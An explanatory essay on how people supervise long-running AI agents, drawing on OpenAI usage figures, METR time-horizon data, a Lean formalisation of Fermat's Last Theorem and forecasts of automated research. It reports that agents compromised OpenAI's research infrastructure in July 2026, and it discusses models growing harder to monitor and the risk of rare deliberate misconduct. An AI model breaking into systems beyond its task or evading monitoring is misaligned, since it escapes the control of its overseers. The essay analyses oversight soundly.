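A person's information advantage shrinks as organisations give AI access to more records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about how the company's researchers use AI agents, describes teams that used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements. Colleagues reported that agents had become very good at this troubleshooting, presumably because they could find the answers in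 code and logs. An agent can't look up what a patient has told only the pharmacist, though it could ask.

People will have to set AI's goals for as long as it works for them, but this doesn't require constant supervision. A minister can set a target for new homes in one sentence and then leave the AI to work on it.

AI could overtake people at choosing which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning made up very little of what their agents wrote. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's November update, gives the researchers' views. They said most of the key ideas behind the latest models came from people, although one specialist in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, credited an agent with important suggestions. Staff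 thought they were still better than AI at picking promising directions, but one of them doubted that this would last long.

Even as AI improves, someone still needs to be responsible. Laws such as the EU's AI Act may require human supervision even where it adds nothing to the result. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people should stay in control even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend. The reason it gives is that something far beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control.

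Society can keep requiring a person to take responsibility for an AI's decisions long after anyone is able to supervise them properly. If a pharmacist signs off on a prescription but can no longer follow the AI's reasons for the dose, the signature doesn't make the prescription any safer.

### Supervising agents that work for hours

People can supervise an AI agent by approving each action, by watching and interrupting, or by checking the finished work. Approving each action can prevent harm, but someone has to be there all the time, which defeats the purpose of an agent that works for hours.

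OpenAI has published figures on how its researchers supervise coding agents. In the six months before its September post, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), shows agents needing less help. The table gives the share of tasks they completed without intervention.

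| Time a person would need | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

These estimates depend on which tasks the researchers chose to hand over. If researchers gave better agents harder work, the figures understate the improvement.

Researchers also have more agents to supervise. According to the Russian report, by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Each day, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day supervising would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work, and an agent can produce a great deal in an hour.

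With so many agents, a researcher can't watch them all and must rely heavily on checking their output. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. When a task stops with an error message, the researcher can at least see where help is needed.

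Checking the finished work can also miss what an agent did along the way. An agent can deliver good code after breaking into a system, and someone who reads only the code won't find out. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security and extended its monitoring.

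### What a 50% success rate leaves to people

The best-known measure of how much AI can do alone is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a person, have the model attempt the tasks, fit a curve relating its chance of success to task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

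In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still needs supervision on tasks of that length, because it gets about half of them wrong. If a manager gives it ten such tasks, somebody has to check all ten results unless the manager can tell which ones are wrong.

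Most employers would want a much higher success rate, and that shortens the tasks considerably. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite work by Ord showing that METR's earlier data fit a simple model, in which a fatal mistake is equally likely at every moment of the task. With a horizon of 27 hours, the chance of completing a task of t hours is then

0.5^(t/27)

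The next table shows the longest task that meets a given standard.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

The drop can be even steeper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this 2025 model had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long.

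Ordinary work is also harder for AI than METR's tests. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By Naam's estimate, forecasts based on METR's measure overstate the OpenAI figure by a factor of 33.

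Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR timed people with general skills, and a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also differ from real projects. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the earlier tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and rarely carried a penalty for a single mistake. Real projects often have unclear instructions, colleagues to coordinate with and errors that are hard to undo.

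METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimate of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter, depending on how quickly the people who set the human times worked. Forecasters can therefore make some use of the trend, but a manager deciding how closely to supervise an agent needs its success rate on the manager's own tasks.

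### When a machine can check the work

A 50% success rate is much less of a problem if a machine can reliably check the result, because the agent can try again until an attempt passes. If each attempt has an even chance and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time. Without a check, five attempts may produce five different answers, and a person has to choose between them. Retrying doesn't help with a task that the agent gets wrong every time, but the check still shows that the agent has failed.

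Mathematics has the most complete check of this kind. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and he took another year to repair it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents rewrote a later version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 18 years of full-time work to read them.

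Nobody had to look for errors in the proof, because Lean checked all of it. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the agents by occasionally telling them which part to do next. In earlier attempts the agents had lost track of the project and failed. They succeeded after moving to a platform that Peng and others had designed, which kept a map of which theorems depended on which. The agents used this map to decide what to prove next. People therefore still contributed priorities and a way of organising the work.

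Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people meant. If someone had written the statement for n = 4 instead of for every n above 2, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of it, although Fermat himself had settled that case. The remaining task was to check that the agents had proved the right statement. This was easy for this theorem because the statement takes one line and Mathlib, an established library of Lean mathematics, already contained it. A program confirmed that the two matched. An odd definition somewhere in the 13 million lines could make the proof harder to reuse, but it couldn't make the final statement false.

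The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a multi-year project to formalise the same theorem, thought the result could make AI-written mathematics easier to check. But he said we learn nothing new about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The theorem was already known to be true, and the agents had a human proof to follow.

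In most other work, an automatic check covers less, which leaves more to the person.

| Work | What a machine can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Every step of the proof | Whether it proves the intended statement |
| Software with tests | The behaviour that the tests cover | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Treatment plan | Known drug interactions and doses | Whether the plan suits this patient |
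| Choice of research project | Very little | Whether the project is worth doing |

AI also tends to be weaker at tasks whose results are hard to check. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct results, which is easier when a computer can recognise them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. In METR's November tests, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

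Agents don't always do better at tasks a computer can check. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, which are hard to check automatically, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing software to run finished models, though a computer can test much of that work. Automatic checks reduce the need for human review even when an agent often fails, because they catch the failures. An agent that usually succeeds at work nobody can check may therefore need more supervision than one that fails half the time at work a computer can check completely.

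### Forecasts of when supervision ends

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. All the forecasters who wrote its update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that this could happen in 2027 but puts the chance of fully automated AI research that year a little below 50%.

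The main new evidence behind these forecasts is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the estimate is based on scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by two economists suggesting that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

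Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have generally expected supervision to last. The National Academies committee thought AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future", and Endsley expected people to go on compensating for AI's limits. Their evidence came partly from AI's failures up to 2023, which are a poor guide to AI in 2027, and partly from decades of experiments on people who monitor automation. The experiments are less dated, but they tested how well people supervise, so they can't show how long AI will need supervision. They found that people supervise badly when a machine rarely fails, which is a reason to doubt that supervision will work.

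Margondai and colleagues, writing in July 2026, take a position between the two. They expect people to move from doing the work to specifying it, verifying it and overseeing the AI. They argue that people keep an advantage in long tasks that demand high reliability, in new problems and in knowing when they are wrong, although that advantage has been shrinking. Much of their evidence is from 2023 to 2025, and they acknowledge that the change in people's roles is barely visible in labour-market data.

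The forecasts and the human-factors research conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to do the work, but people will need to supervise AI for accuracy until they can no longer improve the result. In chess, that point came years after AI could do the work. AI that does excellent research might also still be brittle in a hospital or on a closed freeway.

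The forecasters also don't think people could safely stop supervising such AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says the prospect scares him, because very capable AI that pursued the wrong goals could do enormous harm. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and wants people to supervise it, but warns that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. As AI improves, people may therefore need to correct fewer ordinary mistakes but guard more against rare, deliberate misconduct, which would be much harder to detect.

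For this reason, OpenAI proposes that all developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass people. Before passing the first limit, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards, above all that people could still monitor the models. OpenAI would set the limits largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity tracks a model's ability but doesn't measure whether a person would notice the model doing something wrong, so developers would have to test that separately.
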